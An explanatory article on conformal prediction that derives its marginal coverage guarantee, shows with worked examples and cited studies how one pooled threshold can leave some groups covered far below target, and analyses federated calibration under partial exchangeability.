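# Conformal prediction and group coverage: why one threshold calibrated on pooled data fails when groups differ

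## What does conformal prediction do, and what exactly does it promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for expressing the uncertainty in a model's predictions. An ordinary classifier returns one label, and a regression model returns one number. Conformal prediction turns that output into a prediction set, which is a set of candidate answers that contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. For a photograph of an animal, the set might contain three species; for a patient's blood pressure, it is an interval. A set covers the true answer if it contains it, and the probability of this is called the coverage.

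The method works with any model and assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution. Modern machine learning models are hard to analyse directly, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) identifies the method's main appeal as the formal guarantees it gives for such models, even when data are few. But the 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all the cases a model serves, so coverage can be much lower for some of them.

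### From a model to a prediction set

The most common version, split conformal prediction, divides the labelled data into two parts. One part trains the model, and the other, the calibration data, is used only to set a cut-off. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) uses about 500 calibration images in its image-classification example.

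The user then chooses a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly a candidate answer y fits the input x according to the model, with larger values meaning a worse fit. For a classifier, a common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to label y. For regression, the usual starting point is the absolute residual |y − f(x)|, the distance between y and the model's prediction f(x).

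Write α (alpha) for the miscoverage level, the share of misses the user will tolerate, so that the target coverage is 1 − α. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model on the training data and fix the score function.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration examples, using its true answer.
3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
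4. For a new input x, return every answer y whose score s(x, y) is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold for a classifier is 0.85. The prediction set then contains every label that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. A clear photograph with 0.97 on one label gets a set of one label, while a blurred photograph with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on its top three labels gets a set of three. In regression, if the score is the absolute residual, a threshold of 6 gives the interval f(x) ± 6.

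That interval has the same width for every input, which is a poor fit when some outcomes are much noisier than others. A common fix is to divide the residual by σ(x), an estimate of how large the model's error tends to be at x. The interval becomes f(x) ± qσ(x), where q is the threshold, so it is wider where the estimated error is larger. The four steps stay the same apart from the new score.

The idea goes back to 1998, when Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published *Learning by Transduction*. They used the support-vector machine, a classifier whose decision rule depends on a small number of critical training examples. For each new point they fitted the machine twice, once with each of the two possible labels, and derived a measure of confidence from how many critical examples each fit needed. Refitting for every new point takes a lot of computation. *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*,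 published in 2002 by Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, introduced the split into training and calibration data, which lets the model be fitted only once. The drawback is that neither the model nor the threshold can use all the data.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee requires one assumption, exchangeability, which means that reordering the data points, including the test point, does not change their joint distribution. Loosely, if the points were shuffled, you could not tell which one was the test point.

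Most of statistics and machine learning starts from a stronger assumption than exchangeability, that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Each point then comes from the same distribution, and knowing some of them gives no information about the rest. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. For example, patient files drawn at random from a cabinet without replacement are exchangeable, although each draw changes what is left. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a small numerical case with two binary variables, in which the outcomes (0, 0) and (1, 1) have probability 1/8 each, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) have probability 3/8 each. Swapping the two variables leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the variables are exchangeable. They are not independent, because after a 0 the chance of a 1 is three in four. Exchangeability still requires every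 point, taken on its own, to follow the same distribution.

The proof works by counting ranks. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores, and let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the test point with its true answer filled in. We can't compute Sₙ₊₁ when we make the prediction, because the true answer is unknown, but the proof only requires that Sₙ₊₁ exist. By step 4, the prediction set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is at or below the threshold.

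Because the training data alone fixed the score function, exchangeable data points give exchangeable scores. Assume for now that no two scores are equal, and rank all n + 1 of them from smallest to largest. The test score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. If its rank is k or lower, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so the k-th smallest calibration score lies above it and the set covers the truth. If its rank is higher than k, at least k calibration scores lie below it and the set misses. Coverage is therefore

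k/(n + 1) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1),

which is never less than 1 − α.

If n = 19 and α = 0.1, then (1 − α)(n + 1) = 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest calibration score. The test score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, and the prediction set excludes the true value only when that rank is 19 or 20. Coverage is therefore exactly 18/20, or 90%.

The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the test point. With 20 calibration scores, using the 18th smallest (90% of 20) as the threshold would give coverage of 18/21, which is under 86%. The formula gives the 19th instead, and 19/21 is a little over 90%. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine calibration points for the threshold to be finite. With eight points and α = 0.1, k is 9, but there is no ninth score, so by convention the threshold is infinite and the prediction set includes every possible answer.

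Papadopoulos and colleagues proved the guarantee by treating the calibration and test points as if they were generated in two stages, first an unordered collection of values and then a random order for them. The guarantee follows from the second stage alone, because each value is equally likely to land in the test position, whatever the values are.

The same reasoning explains why the model must not train on the calibration data. A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so the calibration scores would be too small. The test score would then tend to rank near the top, and the threshold would be too low.

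If no scores tie, coverage also cannot be far above the target. Rounding up adds less than one rank, so coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 999 calibration points and a 90% target, the upper limit is 90.1%. If scores do tie, the lower bound still holds but the upper one may not. In the extreme case, where every answer has the same score, every prediction set contains every possible answer and coverage is 100%.

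In an early experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested their method on Boston house prices, using 100 different splits of the data with 99 calibration examples in each. At the 90% level, their intervals covered between 93.6% and 97.7% of the true prices, depending on the type of model. They took this as confirmation that the method is valid. The result supports the lower bound, but the rank argument predicts 90% coverage for random splits and scores without ties, and they did not explain the excess.

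The proof does not require a good model. A poor model produces large scores, which raise the threshold and enlarge the sets until they cover the truth often enough. Angelopoulos and Bates consider a score that is pure random noise. Each set is then a random sample of the labels, just big enough to reach the target coverage, and is useless. Coverage alone is therefore a poor measure of quality, and the size of the sets (the number of labels, or the length of the interval) has to be judged too. In the Boston experiment, prices ranged from 5,000 to 50,000 dollars. With the absolute residual as the score and the best of the three model types, the median interval was 9,500 dollars wide at the 90% level and 15,400 at the 99% level.

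### What the probability averages over

The guaranteed 90% coverage is an average over the random draw of both the calibration examples and the test point.

A hospital that calibrates once keeps using the same threshold, and the coverage it gets depends on which calibration data it happened to draw. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the distribution of this coverage for i.i.d. data without ties. When (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, it is a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1), which has mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With 19 calibration points and a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, and roughly one calibration set in twelve leads to coverage below 80%. With 999 points, the standard deviation is just under one point. More calibration data do not raise the average coverage, but they make a particular threshold much more likely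 to have coverage close to that average.

Coverage is still averaged over test points, even with more data of the same kind. One might want any of three guarantees, which differ in what is held fixed. Let (Xₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₁) be the test point, C(Xₙ₊₁) its prediction set and Gₙ₊₁ its group.

| Kind of coverage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Marginal | P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α |
| Group-conditional, for a named group g | P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) given Gₙ₊₁ = g) ≥ 1 − α |
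| Pointwise conditional, for an exact input x | P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) given Xₙ₊₁ = x) ≥ 1 − α |

Split conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference with a doctor who tells each new patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, for instance by 10 to 15 mmHg. With α = 0.05 and marginal coverage, these statements have a 95% chance of being right, averaged over all possible patients. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if coverage among older patients is far enough above 95% to compensate.

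Group-conditional coverage for the under-25s would exclude that outcome. It would still be an average over all the under-25s, so coverage could be too low among, say, those with a family history of heart disease. Pointwise coverage requires the 95% rate to hold for every exact combination of age, history and symptoms. A patient would naturally take "95%" to mean this, but when inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee it for every distribution and still return useful intervals.

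The word "calibration" can mislead here because it has another meaning in machine learning. A model's stated probabilities are called calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, among all cases to which the model gives a 20% chance of disease, about 20% should have the disease. In symbols, for a yes-or-no outcome Y and a stated probability f(X), the requirement is P(Y = 1 given f(X)) = f(X). A model that gives every patient the population's average disease rate meets this requirement exactly, even though it does not distinguish between patients.

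In conformal prediction, to calibrate means to set the threshold. This doesn't change the model's probabilities, which don't need to be accurate. For example, a classifier that always gives its top label a probability of 0.99 but is right in only 80% of cases has badly calibrated probabilities. Conformal prediction still achieves its 90% coverage, because true labels with low probability in the calibration data raise the threshold until the sets include enough true labels.

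### When the data sit with several clients

Calibration data are often spread across many parties, each with its own local distribution, rather than held by one party as assumed so far. Wen, Simeone and Xing (2026), in *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee*, give healthcare, finance and mobile sensing as examples. One hospital may see older patients than another, or use a different scanner.

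*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes federated learning as a way for several clients, such as hospitals, banks or phones, to train one global model together without moving their private data. *FedCF* (2025) gives the standard set-up for the conformal step, in which there are K clients and client k holds a private calibration set of nₖ examples from its own unknown distribution Pₖ. The test point comes from a mixture of these distributions, which means that a client is chosen at random with given weights and the point is then drawn from that client's distribution.

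The clients still need a threshold, but privacy rules may forbid them to send their calibration data, or even individual scores, to a central server. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) outlines the usual solution. Each client computes its scores locally, and the server receives them only through secure aggregation or as a compact summary of their distribution. The server then approximates the threshold that the combined scores would have given and sends it to every client. This is pooled calibration, in which all clients use a single threshold computed from all of their scores.

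## Why can 90% coverage overall hide a group covered far less often?

Coverage can differ between groups even when one party holds all the calibration data, all data points are drawn independently from the same population, and calibration points are unlimited. A single threshold sets only the average coverage, which can be 90% even when coverage varies widely between groups.

### Two groups, one threshold

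Suppose a model predicts blood pressure for patients in two groups, with 80% in group A and 20% in group B. The score is the absolute residual. Residuals follow a normal distribution with mean 0 in both groups, but their standard deviation is 1 in group A and 3 in group B. The target coverage is 90%, so α = 0.1.

Even a model that predicts the exact average for every kind of patient will have these residuals if blood pressure varies three times as much among otherwise similar patients in group B. Exchangeability also holds, because every patient, in the calibration data or at test time, is drawn independently at random from the same population, and group membership is one of the patient's features.

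With unlimited calibration data, the pooled threshold is the value q that 90% of all scores in the population do not exceed. Let F_g(t) be the share of group g's scores that are at or below t, known as the group's distribution function. Coverage in group g is therefore F_g(q), the share of its true answers that score at or below the threshold. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, state this as a proposition in their study of forecasts for Alzheimer's disease. The only condition on q itself concerns the average:

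0.8 × F_A(q) + 0.2 × F_B(q) = 0.9.

With more groups, the condition is Σ p_g F_g(q) = 1 − α, where p_g is the population share of group g. It does not require any single F_g(q) to be near 90%. For the two normal distributions above, the numerical solution is q ≈ 2.37.

| | Share of patients | Threshold that would give 90% coverage | Coverage at q ≈ 2.37 | Difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
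| Group A | 80% | 1.645 | 98.2% | +8.2 points |
| Group B | 20% | 4.935 | 57.1% | −32.9 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 2.37 | 90% | 0 |

Out of 1,000 patients, about 100 get an interval that misses the true value, as the guarantee allows. About 14 of these patients are among the 800 in group A, and about 86 are among the 200 in group B. Group B's intervals are less than half as wide as they need to be, while group A's are 44% wider than necessary.

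With two groups, the pooled threshold always lies between the groups' own thresholds. *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for continuous scores. A threshold below both would cover less than 90% of each group, so overall coverage would also be less than 90%. The larger of the two thresholds already covers at least 90% of each group, so the pooled threshold need not be any higher. If the groups' own thresholds differ, one group therefore typically gets more than 90% coverage and the other gets less.

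### Why more calibration data does not help

A real calibration set is finite, so its threshold differs somewhat from q. For i.i.d. data, the threshold converges to q as the calibration set grows, provided that scores have positive density around q; Angelopoulos and colleagues include the proof as an exercise. Group B's coverage therefore converges to 57.1%, not to 90%. Its standard deviation across calibration sets is about 2.4 percentage points with 999 calibration points and about 0.24 with 100,000, so more data only makes the under-coverage more predictable.

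Zhong, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They forecast brain biomarkers and cognitive scores for 400 people at follow-up visits one, two and four years later, and counted a visit as covered only if every measured value fell within its interval. At a 90% target, a pooled threshold covered 82.5% of the 40 test visits by patients with the most severe dementia ratings. When the researchers enlarged the calibration set by combining scores from nine of their ten data splits, coverage of these visits fell to 75%. The drop is only three visits, so it may be chance, but the extra data did not close the gap. Among carriers of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, coverage fell from 88.9% to 86.2%.

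### How low a group's coverage can fall

The overall guarantee does put some limit on the damage, and the limit depends on the size of the group. Take a group with population share p. The probability that a random test point belongs to the group and its prediction set misses the truth is p times the group's miss rate. This can't be larger than the overall miss rate, which is at most α. Therefore

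p × (group's miss rate) ≤ α, so the group's coverage is at least 1 − α/p.

Barber and colleagues use this argument to show that a marginal guarantee at the stricter level αp, in place of α, ensures at least 1 − α coverage for every group of share p or more. The same argument also gives the worst case for an ordinary marginal guarantee. When a group's share p is no larger than α, the bound on its coverage is zero or negative, so the group may have no coverage at all. In their doctor example, with 95% marginal coverage, the statements can be wrong for every patient under 25 only if these patients make up no more than 5% of all patients.

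| Group's share of the population | Lowest possible coverage at a 90% target |
|---|---|
| 80% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% or less | 0% |

A group's coverage under a pooled threshold is lowest when every score in the group is higher than every score outside it, because all the misses then fall on that group. Less extreme distributions can come very close to this minimum. If the residuals in group B had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 3, its coverage would be 50.0%, the minimum for a group that makes up 20% of the data.

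A stricter target raises this minimum. With a standard deviation of 3 and a 95% target, the pooled threshold is about 3.47 and coverage in group B is 75.2%, just above the minimum of 75%. Group B falls short of the target by about 20 points instead of 33, but it has 99% of all misses.

Near-worst cases also occur in practice. In *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026) tested conformal prediction on four datasets of chemical compounds with yes-or-no labels. They used a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees), scored each label as 1 minus its predicted probability, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. The groups are the two true labels, so a compound's group is unknown at prediction time. The table compares their results at a 90% target with the minimum that the bound gives for each class size.

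| Dataset and label | Share of the rarer class | Lowest possible coverage | Measured coverage of the rarer class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACE: blocks an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's | 46% | 78% | 89.4% |
| BBBP: passes from the blood into the brain | 23% | 57% | 64.8% |
| Tox21: triggers a stress response in cells | 16% | 38% | 38.9% |
| ClinTox: failed a clinical trial because of toxicity | 8% | 0% | 4.2% |

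On Tox21 and ClinTox, the rarer class has close to the lowest coverage that the guarantee permits. ClinTox has only about 28 such compounds in each test set, so its figure is imprecise, but coverage there is clearly far below 90%. The rarer class in BACE has almost full coverage even though the bound allows a shortfall of 12 points, so the classes in that dataset must have similar scores near the threshold. A group that makes up a small share of the data can have a large shortfall, but only if its scores also differ from those of the other group.

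When the experiment on BBBP was repeated with two other kinds of model, coverage of the rarer class was 63.3% for a neural network that takes the molecule as a graph of atoms and 72.4% for a language model that takes it as text. The problem therefore occurred with more than one type of classifier, although its size depended on the model.

### One group's surplus is another's shortfall

In the two-group example, group A's coverage is 8.2 points above the target and group B's is 32.9 points below it. Weighted by the size of the groups, these differences cancel: 0.8 × 8.2 = 0.2 × 32.9 ≈ 6.6. Gao and colleagues call the general rule a conservation law. They define the coverage error of group g as

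ε_g(q) = F_g(q) − (1 − α),

which is positive when coverage is above the target and negative when it is below. If the pooled scores have a continuous distribution, then

Σ p_g ε_g(q) = 0.

The proof rearranges the equation that defines q. The weighted average of the F_g(q) is 1 − α, so subtracting 1 − α from each of them gives differences whose weighted average is zero. If many scores are tied at q, overall coverage can exceed the target, which makes that average positive. Breaking ties at random brings it back to zero.

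For two groups, the law means that the smaller group's shortfall equals the larger group's surplus multiplied by the ratio of their sizes. In the example the ratio is 4, so each percentage point of surplus in group A means a four-point shortfall in group B. A small surplus in the majority can therefore accompany a serious shortfall in the minority.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives a hypothetical dermatology example in which 95% of patients are white, with 92% coverage, and 5% are black, with 62% coverage. This is compatible with a 90% guarantee because overall coverage is 90.5%. Coverage for black patients could be even lower, at 52%, if overall coverage were exactly 90% and white patients still had 92%, because there are 19 white patients for every black patient.

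Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov checked the relation on BBBP, where the common class was 3.26 times as large as the rarer one. Coverage in the common class was 98.1%, which is 8.1 points above the 90% target. The relation then gives a shortfall of 26.4 points in the rarer class, or 63.6% coverage. They measured 64.8%, and the difference arises because overall coverage was 90.2%, not exactly 90%.

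The relation cannot predict the size of the failure before a model is trained, although Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov say it can. The class sizes are known in advance, but the majority's surplus depends on the model's scores, and anyone who can measure that surplus can measure the minority's coverage at the same time. The relation describes how the errors must balance, and it would also hold if every error were zero.

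### A lower bound on the error

To say how large the errors must be, Gao and colleagues relate them to the groups' own thresholds. Let q_g be the threshold that would give group g coverage of exactly 1 − α. Now pick a group G at random, with probability equal to its population share. Its own threshold q_G and its coverage error ε_G(q) are then random quantities, and each has a variance that measures its spread across groups. The theorem is

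Var(ε_G(q)) ≥ m_eff(q)² × Var(q_G).

Taking square roots shows that the standard deviation of the coverage errors is at least m_eff(q) times the standard deviation of the groups' own thresholds. The factor m_eff(q) measures how densely the scores lie between the pooled threshold and the groups' own thresholds. This density matters because moving a threshold changes a group's coverage by the fraction of the group's scores it passes.

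The proof has four steps:

1. The size of group g's coverage error is the share of its scores that lie between q and q_g.
2. Let m_g be the lowest density of the group's scores on that stretch. The share is then at least m_g × |q − q_g|.
3. Square this and average over the groups. The definition of m_eff(q) is a root-mean-square average of the m_g in which a group counts for more if it is large or if its own threshold is far from q. The mean squared error is therefore at least m_eff(q)² times the average of (q − q_g)².
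4. The average squared distance of the q_g from any fixed number is at least their variance. By the conservation law the errors average zero, so their mean square is also their variance.

In the example, the groups' own thresholds of 1.645 and 4.935 have a standard deviation of 1.32, weighted by group size. Between the pooled threshold and each group's own, the lowest density is 0.048 for group A and 0.069 for group B, which gives m_eff(q) ≈ 0.064. The bound is 0.064 × 1.32 ≈ 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points. The actual root-mean-square error is 16.5 points, nearly twice the bound. The bound is loose because it uses only the lowest densities, and group B's density falls from 0.195 at the pooled threshold to 0.069 at its own.

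Gao and colleagues also ran simulations with known score distributions so they could calculate the bound exactly. When two equally large groups had normally distributed scores with means two standard deviations apart, the error averaged 9.7 points over 40 runs, compared with a bound of 8.5. The bound is zero when the groups have the same threshold.

*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) proves that a group's coverage is at least 1 − α − Δ, where Δ is the largest vertical gap between the distribution function of the group's scores and that of everyone's scores (the Kolmogorov distance). The paper states this for a transformed score, but the argument applies to any score with a continuous distribution. For group B, Δ is about 0.39, so the result guarantees coverage of at least 51%, slightly better than the 50% that follows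 from the group's size alone. If a group's scores closely resemble everyone else's, Δ is small, so the group can lose only a little coverage, however small it is.

### How large the error is in real data

Gao and colleagues measured pooled calibration on three public datasets at a 90% target. For each dataset, they report the root-mean-square coverage error, which is the square root of the average squared group error, weighted by group size.

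| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Root-mean-square error | Lowest and highest group coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | A person's profession, from a short biography | Two genders | 0.0015 | 89.9% (women), 90.2% (men) |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither | Ten genres of text | 0.0150 | 86.7% (*Slate* magazine), 92.0% (government documents) |
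| FACET | A person's occupation, from a photograph | Three age groups and "unknown" | 0.0083 | 89.0% (older), 91.8% (younger) |

For the two text datasets, the model was DistilBERT, a small language model, and the score was 1 minus the probability of the label. For FACET, the model was CLIP, an image model used without further training, and the score penalised long lists of labels.

The errors amount to 0.15, 1.5 and 0.83 percentage points, far below the 16.5 points of the two-group example. Some of this error is noise from the test data, since measured coverage would vary by chance even if true coverage were exactly 90% in every group. With K groups and n test examples, the expected root-mean-square error from chance alone is about √(0.09K/n), which is 0.15 points for Bias in Bios, 0.96 for MultiNLI and 0.93 for FACET. Only the MultiNLI error is clearly larger than chance would produce,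 and the other two are compatible with no gap. Gao and colleagues got similar figures when they repeated the FACET analysis with resampled calibration data, but they kept the same test set, so the repetition does not remove this noise.

Measured coverage for a single MultiNLI genre is also uncertain, with a standard error of about one point, because each genre has only about 980 test examples. Sampling error could explain why fiction's measured coverage was 90.4% even though its own threshold was higher than the pooled one, which in the population would mean coverage below 90%. *Slate*'s shortfall of 3.3 points is too large for sampling error to explain.

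Other studies found errors between these small ones and the near-total failure on ClinTox. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports coverage for 12 groups defined by race and education, averaged over 100 random splits. Coverage ranged from 86.7% for black college graduates to 92.3% for people of Asian or other background with some college education. In an image-classification test by Wen and colleagues, a pooled threshold covered one group of images 85.5% of the time. In a skin-lesion dataset, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* found coverage above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other type of lesion, including melanoma, the most dangerous.

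The Alzheimer's study suggests where to expect large gaps. For each of several patient characteristics, Zhong, Wang and colleagues chose the group they considered most at risk before looking at its coverage. For groups defined by genetic risk or severity of disease, pooled coverage was on average 6.1 points below the target (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). For groups defined by sex, age, education or race, the average shortfall was zero, although some of these groups did fall short, such as people aged 80 or over, whose coverage was about 5 points below the target. Across 90 combinations of group, model and setting with enough calibration data, coverage fell as the ratio of the group's own threshold to the pooled one rose (correlation −0.83). The equation F_g(q) implies a relation of this kind, because a group that needs a much higher threshold usually has many scores above the pooled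 one.

Pooled calibration can thus leave a group's coverage almost exactly on target or reduce it nearly to zero. In the population, every group gets the target coverage when all groups have the same score threshold at that level, even if the rest of their score distributions differ. Groups with the same average error can still have different 90% thresholds, because one may have more very large errors, and large errors determine that threshold. Thresholds that match at 90% may also differ at 95%. In the two-group example, dividing each residual by the correct standard deviation for its group would make the score distributions identical, so one threshold would give both groups 90% coverage.

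## When does pooling data from different clients break exchangeability?

The data in the two-group example were exchangeable, so overall coverage was 90% even though group B had only 57.1%. When separate clients supply the calibration data, exchangeability can fail, and then the usual proof doesn't guarantee even overall coverage.

Clients with very different distributions can still produce exchangeable data, depending on how the data are sampled. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore make too strong a claim when they write, in *Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification*, that heterogeneity among clients "immediately voids all standard conformal prediction guarantees". Four situations are easy to confuse.

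| How the data arise | Exchangeable? | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw with fixed weights picks the client for every point, including the test point | Yes | The ordinary guarantee, averaged over clients |
| Each client supplies a fixed number of calibration points, and a random draw picks the test point's client | No | The test point is exchangeable with the data of its own client |
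| The test point comes from one known client | No, unless all clients have the same distribution | That client's own data give a valid threshold |
| Points from one client share an influence that does not affect the test point | No | Clients may be exchangeable with each other, and points within each client too |

### A random client for every point

Suppose a health service runs two hospitals, A and B, whose patients are groups A and B of the two-group example. The service draws 1,000 calibration patients at random from a joint register, and future patients come from the same register. Each patient is then an independent draw from the mixture 0.8P_A + 0.2P_B, so the data are i.i.d. and the ordinary guarantee holds.

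The number of calibration patients from hospital B is random here, with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of about 13. The 90% guarantee averages over this number as well.

### A fixed number of points from each client

In federated calibration, each hospital usually contributes the calibration set it has, say 800 patients from A and 200 from B, and only the test patient's hospital is random. The pooled data and the test point are then not exchangeable.

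Suppose two clients each contribute one calibration point. Client 1's scores always lie between 0 and 1 (low, L), and client 2's always lie between 2 and 3 (high, H). The test point comes from either client with probability 1/2. In the order client 1, client 2, test point, only two sequences can occur, LHL and LHH, each with probability 1/2. Swapping the second and third positions turns LHL into LLH, which the original procedure never produces, so the swap changes the joint distribution. If the client for each of the three points were instead drawn independently with equal probability, each of the eight possible sequences would have probability 1/8, and no swap would change the joint distribution.

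Shuffling the calibration points does not make them exchangeable with the test point. After a shuffle, each position holds a low score half the time, so all three points have the same distribution, but the calibration pair still always contains one low score and one high score. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, call the unordered collection of all n + 1 points the "bag" of data. Under exchangeability, each point in the bag is equally likely to be the test point. In this example, if the bag contains two low scores and one high score, the test point must be one of the low ones.

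The rank argument therefore fails too. A test score from client 1 is equally likely to fall below or above client 1's calibration score, so it ranks first or second of the three. A test score from client 2 ranks second or third. Overall, the three ranks have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, where exchangeability would give 1/3 each. If the lower calibration score is the threshold, coverage is 1/4, below the 1/3 that the ordinary formula gives. If the higher one is the threshold, coverage is 3/4, above the formula's 2/3.

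Wen and colleagues point out that the problem remains even if a central server holds all the raw data, because the pooled points are still not i.i.d. draws from the mixture. The problem is therefore unrelated to privacy.

### Partial exchangeability

A test patient from hospital B is still exchangeable with the calibration patients from hospital B. Lu and colleagues build their method on this by assuming that, with probability λ_k, the test score is exchangeable with the n_k calibration scores of client k.

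Formally, each client has one extra, unseen score, so client k has a row of n_k + 1 scores. The assumption is that reordering the scores within any row leaves the joint distribution of all the rows unchanged, though moving a score from one row to another may change it. The test score is client k's extra score with probability λ_k.

This is a variant of partial exchangeability, an idea that Lu and colleagues trace to the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose someone tosses two bent coins many times each. Tosses of the same coin are exchangeable, since their order carries no information. A toss of one coin is not exchangeable with a toss of the other, because the coins may be bent differently.

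The assumption does not restrict how the clients' distributions relate to each other or require clients to be independent. For example, some patients may attend both hospitals. Later federated methods, including *FedCF* and the one by Wen and colleagues, rest on the same assumption.

### The guarantee that remains

Let N be the total number of calibration points and K the number of clients. The theorem by Lu and colleagues requires the weights

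λ_k = (n_k + 1)/(N + K),

which are close to the clients' shares of the calibration data. For hospitals with 800 and 200 points they are 79.9% and 20.1%. A deployment mix that differs from the calibration mix needs other tools.

The threshold is the r-th smallest of all N scores, where r = ⌈(1 − α)(N + K)⌉. The ordinary rank would be ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉. (Lu and colleagues write "largest" in the theorem, but their proof counts from the smallest.) Coverage then satisfies

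1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + K/(N + K),

where the upper limit assumes that no scores tie. The proof extends the rank argument from one row of scores to K rows:

1. Let m_k be the number of client k's calibration scores at or below the threshold. The threshold is the r-th smallest score overall, so the m_k add up to r.
2. Suppose the test point comes from client k. Its score is equally likely to take any of the n_k + 1 places in client k's row, and at least m_k of these places count as covered. The chance of coverage is therefore at least m_k/(n_k + 1).
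3. The test point comes from client k with probability λ_k, so overall coverage is at least Σ λ_k m_k/(n_k + 1). The chosen weights make λ_k/(n_k + 1) equal to 1/(N + K) for every client. The sum is therefore r/(N + K), which is at least 1 − α.
4. For the upper limit, each row can have at most one more covered place than step 2 counts, and the row that supplies the threshold has none. Coverage is therefore at most (r + K − 1)/(N + K). Rounding up adds less than 1 to r, so this is below 1 − α + K/(N + K).

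With several clients, the threshold depends on which value in each row is the unseen one, so m_k can vary even when we know which values are in each row. In step 2, Lu and colleagues treat m_k as fixed at that point, with only the order left to chance. The step is still correct if m_k stands for its average, because the test score is at or below the r-th smallest of the N calibration scores exactly when it is at or below the r-th smallest of all N + 1 scores, including itself. Reordering client k's row does not change the r-th smallest of all N + 1 scores, and at least m_k scores in the row are at or below it.

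With five clients, 1,000 calibration points in total and a 90% target, r is 905 instead of the ordinary 901, and coverage lies between 90% and 90.5%. The threshold is finite only if r is at most N. At a 90% target, this requires an average of at least nine calibration points per client, whereas the ordinary method requires at least nine in total.

### What the ordinary rank costs

Many users will simply pool the scores and keep the ordinary rank. The proof shows what they risk. Steps 1 to 3 work for any rank, so with the ordinary rank, coverage is at least

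(1 − α)(N + 1)/(N + K),

and the shortfall from 1 − α is at most

(1 − α)(K − 1)/(N + K).

With one client, the shortfall is zero. With five clients, 1,000 points and a 90% target, it is 0.9 × 4/1,005, or about 0.36 percentage points. A more general theorem in Lu and colleagues' appendix gives the same bound when the weights and the threshold are exact.

The small example with low and high scores reaches this limit. It has N = 2, K = 2 and a target of 1/3, so the formula gives a maximum loss of 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The actual loss is 1/3 − 1/4, which is also 1/12.

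In larger samples, coverage reaches the limit only when the clients are very unequal. Suppose one client has 996 points and four others have one point each, and the scores from those four always exceed the threshold. Coverage with the ordinary rank is then exactly 901/1,005, or 89.65%. The four small clients supply 0.4% of the calibration points but 0.8% of the test points, because of the "+ 1" in the weights.

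If all clients have the same number of points, almost nothing is lost. Let c_k be the probability that a new point from client k is covered. Counting the places in step 2 exactly, for scores without ties, gives

n_k c_k = (average of m_k) − p_k,

where p_k is the probability that client k supplies the threshold and its unseen score is at or below it. Summing over clients gives Σ n_k c_k = r − p, where p is the sum of the p_k and is at most 1. With clients of equal size, overall coverage is therefore (r − p)/N, which lies between (r − 1)/N and r/N. For the ordinary rank of 901 and 1,000 points, that is between 90.0% and 90.1%, however many clients there are and however much they differ.

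The corrected rank can therefore overshoot when there are many small clients. The table shows this for 1,000 calibration points, clients of equal size and a 90% target.

| Clients | Points per client | Bound on the loss with the ordinary rank | Actual coverage with the ordinary rank | Corrected rank | Actual coverage with the corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.36 points | 90.0–90.1% | 905 | 90.4–90.5% |
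| 50 | 20 | 4.2 points | 90.0–90.1% | 945 | 94.4–94.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 8.1 points | 90.0–90.1% | 990 | 98.9–99.0% |

Lu and colleagues attribute the higher rank to looseness in their analysis. With 100 clients, the higher rank raises coverage to about 99%, so the prediction sets are larger than a 90% target requires.

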